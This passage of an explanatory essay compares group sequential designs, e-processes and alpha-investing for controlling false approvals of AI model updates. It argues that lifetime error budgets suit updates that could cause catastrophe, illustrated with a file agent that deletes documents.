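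This freedom reduces power when the schedule is fixed. In the twenty-look trial that Sokolova and Sokolov simulated, a group sequential design detected a real effect 86.1% of the time, and an e-process 72.3%. The Bayesian rule, recalibrated to a threshold of about 99.8%, detected it 68.8% of the time. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process was more powerful than the group sequential design.

Sokolova and Sokolov therefore recommend group sequential methods for trials with fixed schedules, and e-processes where unplanned looks or extensions are likely. Their example is REMAP-CAP, a long-running trial of pneumonia treatments that began adapting to COVID-19 within two days of the pandemic being declared. It enrolled more than 24,000 patients in 15 countries, and the course of the pandemic determined its timetable. An e-process still needs careful design, because it may have very little power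 if it is tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the real one.

An AI developer can use the same freedom to resume testing a candidate after its data run out. But the next candidate is a new hypothesis, so its evidence has to start again from 1. If every candidate gets its own e-process at the 5% level, the chance of a false approval builds up just as it does with ordinary tests. A developer who wants a lifetime limit on that chance still has to divide the allowance among the candidates. deVadoss also treats the division of allowance between audits as a separate budgeting choice.

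### When a share is the wrong limit

A limit on the share of false approvals suits mistakes that a developer can find and reverse. If 5 of 100 updates make a file agent slightly slower at sorting documents, the developer can remove them later, and the other 95 are probably worth the trouble. Insisting on a 95% chance of no mistakes would mean rejecting many useful updates. deVadoss suggests that the share of bad approvals is also what a regulator cares about, which is plausible for a regulator that oversees many systems whose failures are limited and recoverable.

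If a mistake could be catastrophic, the number of false approvals matters more than their share of all approvals. Suppose each false approval has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The table compares a process in which 5% of approvals are false with one that keeps a 5% lifetime budget under plain spending.

| Total approvals | False approvals at a 5% share | Chance of disaster at a 5% share | Chance of disaster with a 5% lifetime budget |
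|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1% | at most 0.05% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | at most 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 39% | at most 0.05% |

If the permitted share is fixed, the expected number of disasters grows with each approval. To match the lifetime budget of 5% over 1,000 approvals, the developer would have to lower the share to 0.005%, which is about as strict as dividing the budget equally among 1,000 tests.

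A developer can also easily dilute the share of approvals that are false. Under alpha-investing, it could split one proven improvement into twenty small updates and collect the reward twenty times. The extra 100 percentage points of allowance would allow one more false approval on average, and the rule would not prevent the developer from using them to test something dangerous. The share would be the same whether the falsely approved update had a clumsy menu or a fault that wipes customers' records.

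A developer could use both kinds of limit. Updates to the file agent's menus could share an alpha-investing ledger, while updates that affect what it may delete could have a lifetime budget with online fallback. The developer must never use rewards from the first group to fund tests in the second. The developer also has to assign each update to a group before testing it, which can be difficult. For example, a change to how the agent interprets "tidy this folder" may look like a wording change but could affect which files the agent deletes.
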